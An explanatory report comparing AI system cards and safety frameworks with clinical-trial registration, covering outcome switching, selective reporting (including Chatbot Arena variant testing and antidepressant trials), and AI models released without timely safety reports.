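# Are AI safety tests planned in advance and fully reported? Completeness and prespecification in system cards and safety reports

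## What it means for a safety report to be complete and planned in advance

A system card is the report an AI developer publishes about the tests it ran on a model and the safeguards it built, usually when it releases the model. A safety framework is the company's policy, published earlier, on which risks it tests for, which results count as dangerous, and what it will do if it gets such a result. Readers can compare the two documents to check whether the company reported every test it had announced, and whether it decided what to measure, and what score would matter, before it knew the results. Medical researchers have asked the same two questions about clinical trials for decades, and have often found that the trials fell short.

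### Where the two documents come from

The system card developed from the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each machine-learning model they release. They were worried about bias, such as the disproportionate errors that commercial face-recognition systems made on darker-skinned women, which came to light only after companies had deployed the systems. A model card would give the model's intended use, the performance measures its developers chose and why, the decision thresholds (the score at which a classifier's output counts as a yes), the test data, and the results for different groups of people. The card describes testing after the fact and has no section for a plan written beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues also left developers free to tailor the sections to the model and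 the audience.

Today's system cards, also called model cards, model reports or safety cards, are much longer. Many discuss dangerous-capability tests at length, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who proposed a checklist for such reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, observed that companies cite the test results to support important claims about risk but differ widely in how much they disclose about the tests. Some companies now also publish a risk report, in which they argue for an overall level of risk across their models.

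Safety frameworks are newer. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, traces the idea to its own work in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it called a living document. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. Four more joined later, and METR at one point counted twelve that had published one.

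The frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, and five of them date from February 2026 or later. Comparing a system card with the plan therefore requires knowing which version was in force when testing began.

### From framework to release

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in some detail how the company intends to move from plan to decision. That process begins with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

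No exam measures that directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies. They cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that would signal that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies and outside testing. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. The company then publishes the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing the model, though it reserves the right to redact or summarise.

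In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that accompanied this version, OpenAI promised to keep publishing such findings with each frontier model release. The framework is still in use, and OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of a newer document that relates the company's practices to Californian and European rules.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. Five months later, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on tests of an upcoming model together with expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. A rule-out result is a test result that the company said in advance would show a model has not reached a threshold. If the company hasn't specified such a result,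 it can interpret a low score however it prefers.

OpenAI writes that it sets the indicative thresholds in advance, but the framework contains no figures for them. A reader who has only the framework and the system card therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI set a threshold before or after it saw the score. The decision also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above or below the threshold does not settle it. There is a decent reason for this latitude, since a test may turn out to be broken and a mechanical rule would then produce a bad decision.

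### Complete, planned, and the ways to fall short

An outcome is the specific thing a test measures, and its definition has to include the metric, the conditions and the time of measurement. An example is "the share of 100 virology questions answered correctly on the first attempt, with web search, by the final version of the model, before release". "Performance on virology questions" is too vague. If the number of attempts or the version of the model changes, it is a different outcome, even if the test has the same name.

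Completeness is the share of announced tests and outcomes whose results the company reports, with any omissions explained. If a company announces ten tests and publishes results for eight, readers need an explanation for the other two. Prespecification means fixing outcomes, thresholds and analysis before the results are known. Preregistration also requires the company, or whoever runs the test, to deposit the prespecified plan in a time-stamped record that others can check later. A threshold in an internal memo may be prespecified, but outsiders would have to take the company's word for it.

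A report can be complete without being planned in advance, and vice versa. A company might publish every result but choose its thresholds after seeing the data. Or it might follow its plan exactly but leave out the unfavorable results.

A company can depart from its plan in four ways:

1. It releases the model and publishes no safety report at all.
2. It publishes a report but leaves out a test it had announced.
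3. It changes a measure or a threshold without notice.
4. It adds a new test without saying that the test was unplanned.

The last three are forms of outcome switching, which means dropping, replacing or adding outcomes after making the plan, without saying so. Changes that are disclosed don't count, and evaluators often have good reasons to make them. A test may become so easy that every new model gets full marks, a better way of prompting may appear, or someone may notice strange behaviour halfway through and build a test to investigate it. In *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues write that a plan should be "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", with each deviation recorded and justified.

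OpenAI, for example, stopped tracking persuasion as a category under its 2025 framework and listed that decision, with its reasons, in a change log. Even if the decision was wrong, it was an open change and not outcome switching, because any reader could see it and argue with it.

More testing is usually better, even when it wasn't planned. It becomes a problem when a company runs several extra tests, likes one of the results, and presents it as though it had always been the main measure.

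A measure of completeness can also mislead, because outsiders can only count the tests that a company announced. A company that announces very few can easily score full marks. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very limited information on why the companies had chosen the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had tested the model on others without reporting the results.

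### What selection does to a score

Selective reporting can mislead even when every reported number is real. Suppose a model is above a danger threshold, but tests are noisy, so any one test set-up has a 20% chance of producing a score below the threshold. A company that runs one set-up and reports it has a 20% chance of giving a false all-clear. If the company instead runs five set-ups, each with independent noise, and chooses which result to report, the chance that all five scores land above the threshold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one falls below it, so that the company could report a false all-clear, is therefore about 67%.

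The size of the error also grows with the number of scores to choose from. If ten equally good scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the most favourable will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations from the truth.

| Set-ups tried | Chance that at least one falls below the line by luck | Average error of the most favourable score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 |
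| 2 | 36% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.5 |

For example, if a model's true score is 50, the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, and scores above 45 count as dangerous, then the lowest of ten runs will average about 44. The company could publish that lowest score, which is a real test result, and make a dangerous model look safe.

The company can reduce this error without running fewer tests. Suppose it runs the same five set-ups but commits beforehand to call the model safe only if all five scores fall below the line. The chance of a false all-clear is then 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If it commits instead to going by the majority, the chance is about 6%. Both figures are far below the original 67% because the company fixes the rule in advance and applies it to the full set of results.

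These figures assume that the set-ups err independently. In practice, five tests of one model have a lot in common, perhaps the same questions or the same prompting, and tend to err together. Choosing which results to report therefore has less effect than the table suggests, and the all-five rule also gives less protection.

### Which result the tester is hoping for

Carro and colleagues compare AI developers with drug developers, who have reason to want their drugs to look effective. The comparison is straightforward for general abilities such as mathematics or coding, where an AI developer wants high scores much as a drug company wants patients to recover. But an AI developer usually wants its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, such as a weapons test, because a low score means fewer safeguards to build and no delay.

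Careless work therefore helps the developer in a dangerous-capability test, because it lowers the model's score and the developer is hoping for a low score. In a drug trial, carelessness hurts the sponsor, because a real benefit is harder to detect when patients skip doses and nurses record symptoms badly.

Test results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each try has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Which figure matters depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying.

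According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), companies intend their evaluations to elicit a model's full capabilities. OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. It treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. Readers of a system card still need to know how thorough the elicitation was. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a model may score low because it lacks the ability, because elicitation was weak, or because safeguards were active during the test, and that reports often leave it unclear which. In their checklist, they therefore ask for details of elicitation and for the results that would rule a capability in or out.

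The closer medical parallel is probably testing for side effects, where the sponsor also hopes to find nothing. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which exposed many patients to cardiovascular risk by obscuring worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

Developers do not always have an incentive to report low scores, though. Skill at finding software flaws is dangerous but also commercially valuable, so a developer may be happy to announce a high score in cybersecurity. There seems to be no similar market for help with nerve agents.

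### A measured case: Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection in AI testing concerns general ability, where developers want to score high. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time, excluding ties. A place near the top brings a developer a lot of publicity.

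*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published the score of only one. To find these versions, the researchers collected 5,864 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. On the main leaderboard, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, tested before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then published one model, which entered in second place.

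How much did this inflate scores? There are two separate effects, and the argument that followed was largely about which of them counts.

The first is luck. Singh and colleagues calculate that after 3,000 votes, a rating has noise with a standard deviation of 6.34 points. If a company submits 50 identical copies of a model and keeps the top score, their formula gives an upper bound of 17.7 points on the average gain. The exact average for 50 normal draws is nearer 14. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at around 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck are therefore fairly close, and 11 points would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to under 52%.

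Real variants, however, differ in training, and some suit the Arena's voters better than others. In a simulation with variants of differing quality, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. (The paper's summary box still gives 100 points for ten variants, but the main text and appendix support the lower figure.) LMArena fairly objected that this number depends entirely on how much spread in quality the researchers chose. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it added that the simulation mixes up lucky noise with the choice of a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

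The researchers also tested this in practice. They submitted two identical copies of a small model under different names, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, and the experiment is informative because a company exploits this noise when it picks its best score to publish. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Each pair is a single trial, so neither gap is a good estimate of the typical gain. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

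LMArena also denied that any of this was secret or reserved for favourites. It wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that new votes after release soon correct a score inflated by luck. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought LMArena's first replies missed the most interesting point, which was the unpublished scores. If a company can try dozens of variants and withdraw all but the best one, readers never learn how many attempts it took or how the company's models usually perform.

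Both positions have some merit, and the disagreement also applies to safety tests. If a developer trains ten variants, tests them all for knowledge of weapons and releases the one that truly knows least, the public gets a safer model. Testing a single model under ten set-ups and reporting the lowest score makes the measurement worse without making the model any safer. LMArena relies on new votes to correct lucky scores over time, but a system card has no such correction. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Arena study as a warning of what might happen in safety testing in future, and do not claim that it had already happened.

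Even a single published score can mislead readers about what was tested. The Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. The leaderboard's operator wrote that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time for each company. The operator has adopted neither for unreleased models. Since LMArena (2025) revised its policy in September 2025, it has openly allowed several private variants and marked a released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Under the current rules, which Arena (2026) updated in April, nobody can pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score regardless of the result. A company can still withdraw an unreleased model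 partway through a test, and if the test finishes, Arena sends the result only to the company.

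## Clinical trials: checking published results against registered plans

Arena can commit to publishing the score of every public model because it runs the tests itself. In clinical trials, however, the company or research team that plans a trial usually also collects the data, writes the paper and hopes that the treatment works. Medicine's main safeguard is to have researchers publicly register their plan before they enrol the first patient, so that others can later compare the plan with the paper.

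### How a trial registry works

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial before it starts. They enter its purpose and design, who can take part, and which outcomes they will measure. Usually one or two of these are primary outcomes, which the trial is mainly meant to measure. The rest, often a dozen or so, are secondary. The registry assigns the trial a number and a date. Researchers can edit the entry later, but registries that meet the World Health Organization's criteria must keep a history of changes, so readers can check what the entry contained when the trial began.

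A registered plan has to name specific outcomes. Goldacre, a researcher at the University of Oxford, explained in *Nature* in 2016 that "cardiovascular health" could mean many different measurements, so researchers should name the blood tests and symptom scales they will use, the dates, and any cut-off values. Otherwise they can choose among measurements, much as an AI developer can choose among test set-ups. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a lucky result, a useless drug has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

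ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, opened in 2000. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of editors from leading journals, adopted a policy of considering only trials that researchers had registered before enrolling anyone. Registration has risen substantially but is still not universal. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, cites a 2014 survey of 168 high-impact medical journals, which found that only 78 required registration.

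A registry entry is a summary and often leaves important details unspecified. The full plan is the protocol, which explains how the researchers will run the trial. A statistical analysis plan, sometimes a separate document, describes how they will analyze the data. Researchers can post both on a registry or in a journal, but many don't.

### What the reporting standards ask for

CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first published in 1996. Under the 2010 version, authors were to define every planned primary and secondary outcome, including how and when they measured it, and to report and explain any change to these outcomes after the trial began.

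The *CONSORT 2025* guide gives an example of a well-reported change to a trial's outcomes. The trial's original primary outcome was death from any cause. Partway through, a monitoring board that did not know which patients had received which treatment noticed that fewer were dying than expected, and that the trial was too small to give a clear answer. The steering committee therefore added a second primary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart disease and had been listed first among the secondary outcomes. The published report described the change, the reason for it and the circumstances, so readers could judge whether it had been made to get a better result.

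Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, revised the checklist, which now has 30 items. Authors should give the registry number and date, and tell readers where to find the protocol and (a new request) the statistical analysis plan. They should define each outcome in four parts:

- the measurement, such as systolic blood pressure
- the metric, such as the change since the start of the trial
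- the way they combine patients' values, such as a median
- the time point

They should then give a result for every primary and secondary outcome. The item on changes now explicitly covers unplanned analyses as well as unplanned outcomes.

*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) updated SPIRIT, the companion checklist for protocols, at the same time. The updated checklist has 34 items. A protocol should have a version date and define its outcomes in the same four parts, so that a reader can compare the plan and the paper line by line. It should also explain how the researchers will communicate amendments and what authority the sponsor has over the trial's design, analysis and reporting.

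Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which 25 of 27 CONSORT items were reported more completely in journals that endorsed the checklist than in journals that didn't. They add that nobody can prove the checklist caused the difference. Careful journals may be more likely to endorse it.

### COMPare: 67 trials in six weeks

Endorsing a standard is also much easier than enforcing it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers. The team wanted to know how often the published outcomes matched the planned ones and how the journals would respond when told of a mismatch.

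For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later one with a change log that let them work out the original outcomes. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol of this kind. For the rest, the researcher used the registry entry as it stood before the trial started. The researcher then listed every planned outcome, read the paper and its appendices, and marked each outcome as reported, missing, or moved between primary and secondary. They listed separately any outcome in the paper that wasn't in the plan. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it in full. Assessing each trial took between one and seven hours.

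The team's rules were fairly generous. The team accepted differences in wording, results in an online appendix, and any change the authors had declared, whatever reason they gave.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | New outcomes not declared as new | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 32 | 5 of 5 |
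| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 25 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 53 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 192 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 63 | 0 of 20 |
| All five | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 450 of 818 (55%) | 365 | 23 of 58 (40%) |

Overall, researchers correctly reported about three-quarters of their primary outcomes and just over half of their secondary ones. They also added new outcomes, declaring only about 14% of them as new and leaving 365 undeclared. Fifty-eight of the 67 trials had at least one problem that called for a correction letter.

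The differences between journals are hard to interpret, because the *BMJ* and *Annals* published only eight of the trials between them. Papers in the *New England Journal* had the best record of the five journals on primary outcomes, reporting all but one correctly, but one of the worst on secondary outcomes, leaving out or misreporting more than half. The journal's trials had nearly half of all the secondary outcomes in the study, so they lower the overall share reported correctly. In the other four journals together, that share is 63%.

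The journals' handling of the letters was arguably worse than the original reporting. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit letters, then took an average of 150 days to publish those it accepted. Only one trial, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

The COMPare team departed from its own plan, and its paper reports the changes and the reasons for them. At the end of the study, the team added two outcomes. One was the share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome, which let the team compare its figures with earlier research. The other was the share with a public protocol, added because some editors had argued that protocols were more reliable than registries. The team also dropped a plan to send journals corrected tables, which proved impractical. It posted its coding sheets online, where annoyed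 researchers and editors had reason to look for mistakes. By the team's own account, these critics found two real errors among 756 discrepancies.

### The objections

A deputy editor of the *New England Journal* defended its practice in an exchange that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues later published in full. He wrote that the journal had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that reviewers and editors used their judgement about which data to include, and that there wasn't space for every secondary outcome. He added that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol and registry entry.

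The editor's point about space is weak, since the same papers reported 63 outcomes that nobody had planned, and the missing outcomes could have gone in an appendix. The point about access is stronger. The journal had a pre-trial protocol available for 19 of its 22 trials, by far the best record of the five. But checking a paper against its protocol takes a trained team several hours, so a doctor won't do it before prescribing, and most readers probably assume that the journal already has.

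Editors at *Annals* objected to checking papers against registry entries, which they said were often vague, outdated or wrong. They said that they themselves relied on protocols. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) partly supports their objection. It reviewed 27 earlier studies and found that, in the median study that checked, 15% of registry entries left the primary outcome undefined or unclear. However, none of the five *Annals* trials had a public pre-trial protocol, so outsiders could check them only against the registry. *Annals* had printed a statement that the protocol for one of them was available on request, but when the COMPare team requested it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected the statement, and in April 2016 it began requiring authors to submit protocols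 for publication. It told journalists that it had planned this before COMPare raised the matter.

The *Annals* editors also wrote that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship", because planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. Goldacre and colleagues agreed that plans may need to change, but complained that the papers didn't mention the changes.

Both journals also argued that the discrepancies had not affected the main findings. This is the best objection, and COMPare can't refute it, because the team did not examine whether the switches made treatments look better. The team accepted that not all misreporting would change a trial's overall finding, but replied that tolerating harmless switches makes harmful ones easier to hide. That seems right, because a reader who sees only the paper can't tell whether it contains a switch, or whether the switch is harmful. Still, COMPare's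 percentages measure how often reporting went wrong, not how often it misled anyone about a treatment.

Twenty trial teams replied to the 23 published letters. A companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), also titled *COMPare*, analyses their replies. Two of the teams' objections deserve the most attention.

One team had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and objected that COMPare had counted each time point as a separate outcome. COMPare was following CONSORT, and the rule has a good reason behind it, because a treatment may look effective at three months and useless at twelve, which lets researchers choose which result to report. But the team was right that this inflates the totals. Their trial contributed 21 undeclared outcomes, apparently most of the 25 that COMPare counted in the *BMJ*. The total of 365 is therefore a weaker measure of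 how many trials went wrong than it seems.

The other objection was about timing. The researchers behind a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure wrote that they had fixed their analysis before "data lock and unblinding", meaning before anyone could see which patients had received which drug. COMPare replied that the plan has to date from before the trial starts. The researchers had a fair point about the risk of bias, since it is hard to pick a flattering outcome without knowing which group did better. The *CONSORT 2025* guide also treats changes made after unblinding as much more problematic. But readers still needed to know about the change to weigh it, and Goldacre and colleagues found conflicting sets of "prespecified" outcomes in the registries and the protocol for this trial.

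The *New England Journal* gave reporters a list of six errors it said COMPare had made in assessing a hepatitis C trial. One concerned an outcome that COMPare had marked as missing: whether patients were free of the virus at week four. The editors pointed to a week-four figure in the paper, but that figure was for the fourth week of treatment. The plan had specified the fourth week after treatment ended, when a relapse would show. Goldacre and colleagues concluded that the editors were wrong on all six points. They were judging their own dispute, though they published the documents along with their answers.

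### How common switching is

COMPare's sample was small, but other researchers have made similar comparisons since registries became common. Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 such studies and found that a median of 31% of trials published a primary outcome that differed from the registered one. The share ranged from 0% (0 of 66 trials) to 100% (1 of 1), and most of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias.

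The results vary partly because the studies used different versions of the registry entry. Eighteen studies compared the paper with the entry as it stood when they looked it up, and found a median discrepancy of 26%. Six studies had figures for trials whose outcomes were registered before the trial began, and their median was 41%. The most likely explanation is that some trial researchers later edit the entry to match the paper, which would hide the discrepancy from anyone who checks only the current version.

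Eight of the studies examined whether changes to outcomes favoured the treatment. In the median study, half of the changes helped produce a statistically significant result. Researchers could not judge many other changes because the original outcome's result was never published, so Jones and colleagues think the true effect is larger. Of nine studies that compared funding sources, eight found no clear difference and one found that industry-funded trials were more consistent with their registered plans.

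The figures haven't obviously improved since. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) covers 559 randomly selected trial reports. Four of the trials had no registration, 92 were registered only after the study ended, and 74 had no clear primary outcome in the registry. Of the 389 that could be checked, 130 (33%) had changed at least one primary outcome. Fewer than half of the 559 trials therefore had both a usable advance plan and a paper that kept to it.

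### Large heart trials before and after registration

If registration stops researchers from choosing their best result, fewer trials should succeed once it becomes standard. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this drop in 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier teams had registered their trial before publishing, and all of the later ones had.

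Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present those results as their main findings, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin themselves write that this result doesn't prove registration works, although people often cite it as proof. Every trial after 2000 was registered and no earlier trial was, so they could not separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around the same time. They could rule out a few alternatives, because the later trials were no more likely to test a drug against another active treatment (which is harder to beat than a placebo), and nearly all had some industry support, which ought to make favourable results more likely. But ordinary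 care for heart patients had improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become much more involved in designing trials.

The primary outcomes also changed. Going by the trials listed in the paper, roughly half of the earlier ones measured something like blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can usually change more easily than it can prevent a death. Only four of the 25 later trials did, and the other 21 counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes. This change can't fully explain the drop in successes, because even among trials that counted such events, successes fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. But it does suggest that the two groups of trials were designed to answer somewhat different questions.

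Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as preregistered if its researchers had registered it before publication. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them were probably under way before anyone could have registered them. Their researchers may well have chosen the outcomes at the start, but the registry entries don't show that.

Very large trials often fail anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 of them, and 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that, the 57% before 2000 looks suspiciously high and the later 8% looks rather low. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but this comparison can't show how much.

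### Antidepressants: when a regulator has the missing results

Comparing a paper with a registry can show that a result is missing, but not what the result was. For new drugs in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has the missing result, because a company seeking approval must submit the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including unfavorable ones. FDA staff judge each trial by its planned primary outcome, and the agency publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves.

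*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared these FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review, recounts that the FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

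Turner and colleagues provide much stronger evidence of harm than COMPare does, because they had both the plan and the result for every trial and could show in which direction the omissions biased the published results.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013. Journal articles agreed with the FDA on all 15 positive trials and on seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The articles overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs. That was still about a fifth of the newer drugs' true effect, which was about 0.24.

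The FDA had records of seven trials of vilazodone, one of the four drugs. Journals published the two positive trials but none of the five negative ones. Turner and colleagues list no registry number for any of the negative trials, so even a reader who searched a registry carefully might not have known they existed.

Trials that do get published can also be misreported. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (2018) covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the 74 older ones, and reports that ten negative trials became positive in print because the papers left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones. Without the FDA's reviews, nobody could have established that those ten trials had failed under their original plans.

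The improvement in the newer trials came after journals began requiring registration and a 2007 US law required companies to report results, but those rules may not have caused it. As with the heart trials, this is a before-and-after comparison, and it covers only four new drugs of a single type. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them easier to publish regardless of their results.

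Laws in the United States, Britain and Europe now call for researchers to post results on a registry within 12 months of finishing a trial. The World Health Organization asked for the same in 2015. But Jones and colleagues described researchers' use of the American results database as mixed, and ten years later the *CONSORT 2025* guide still cites strong evidence that the results of many trials are hard to get. A legal deadline helps only if someone checks who has missed it and enforces it.

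### What the checkers had to work with

None of these studies required access to a laboratory or a company's private files. The COMPare team used public documents. They needed each plan to have a date, to show that it was not written to fit the results, and a history of edits, to show whether it was changed later.

The checks also required outcomes definite enough to count, and they failed where the registry entry was vague. When an entry gives an outcome's measurement and time point, people who disagree about whether the paper reports that outcome can check the paper, as in the argument over the hepatitis trial.

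Finally, the people checking the results did not answer to the sponsor, though their independence was a matter of degree. Goldacre and colleagues had no stake in the treatments, but they depended on journals to publish their own research and declared this as a conflict of interest. They could expose discrepancies but couldn't make anyone fix them. The FDA could demand results before approving a drug, so Turner and colleagues were able to count the trials missing from the published literature.

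AI safety frameworks give outsiders less to check against than registered trial plans do. When a company doesn't publish its thresholds, as OpenAI doesn't, nobody outside it can score a system card the way COMPare scored a paper. This is one reason some researchers have proposed preregistering AI evaluations. For now, outsiders can most easily check the simplest promise, that a company will publish a report at all.

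## Models released with no safety report of their own, or a late one

When a company releases an AI model without a safety report, outsiders can see that the report is missing and check whether the company had promised one. They usually can't tell whether the company ran the tests or what it found. Researchers could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA had records of them, but outsiders rarely have comparable records for AI models.

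### What the companies promised

In July 2023, several AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. In the sixth, they promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope" (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Each report should cover the safety evaluations the company conducted, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

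The qualifiers allow a lot of discretion. Companies need to report dangerous-capability tests only to the extent that disclosure is "responsible". The requirement applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. It isn't clear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, nearly every major model since then has needed a report. A company whose new model is only the second best in the world doesn't have to publish anything if "current" means the day of release.

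The sixth commitment also sets no deadline for the report, although the White House's introduction suggests it should be out by launch day. The White House wrote there that companies must make sure products are safe before introducing them to the public, and that this includes publishing test results.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, now including xAI, made a similar promise. According to the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to "publicly report" their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to be open about how they do this, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets disproportionately to the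 public benefit, but should still share it with trusted bodies such as their home government.

The Seoul commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but they set no deadline for reports and don't clearly require a separate one for each model. The 12-month deadline for reporting clinical trial results would be far too slow for AI, where a model may be out of date within a year, but a fixed deadline at least lets outsiders tell when a report is late.

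| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | After 22 days | Promised a card before expanding access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short card after 22 days, dangerous-capability results after 34 | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None planned at release | "Not a frontier model" |
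| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | None at launch | No reply to reporters; an adviser said the company had run tests |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Card for the standard version only | None found for this model |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google) | 12 February 2026 | None of its own at launch | An older model's evaluations applied |

### Reports that came weeks after launch

OpenAI released deep research, a tool that carries out long research tasks online, without a system card. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published the same month, OpenAI wrote that it regularly publishes cards for new frontier systems and would share one for deep research "before we expand access". That commitment did not cover the first users. TIME reported that the card appeared 22 days after launch.

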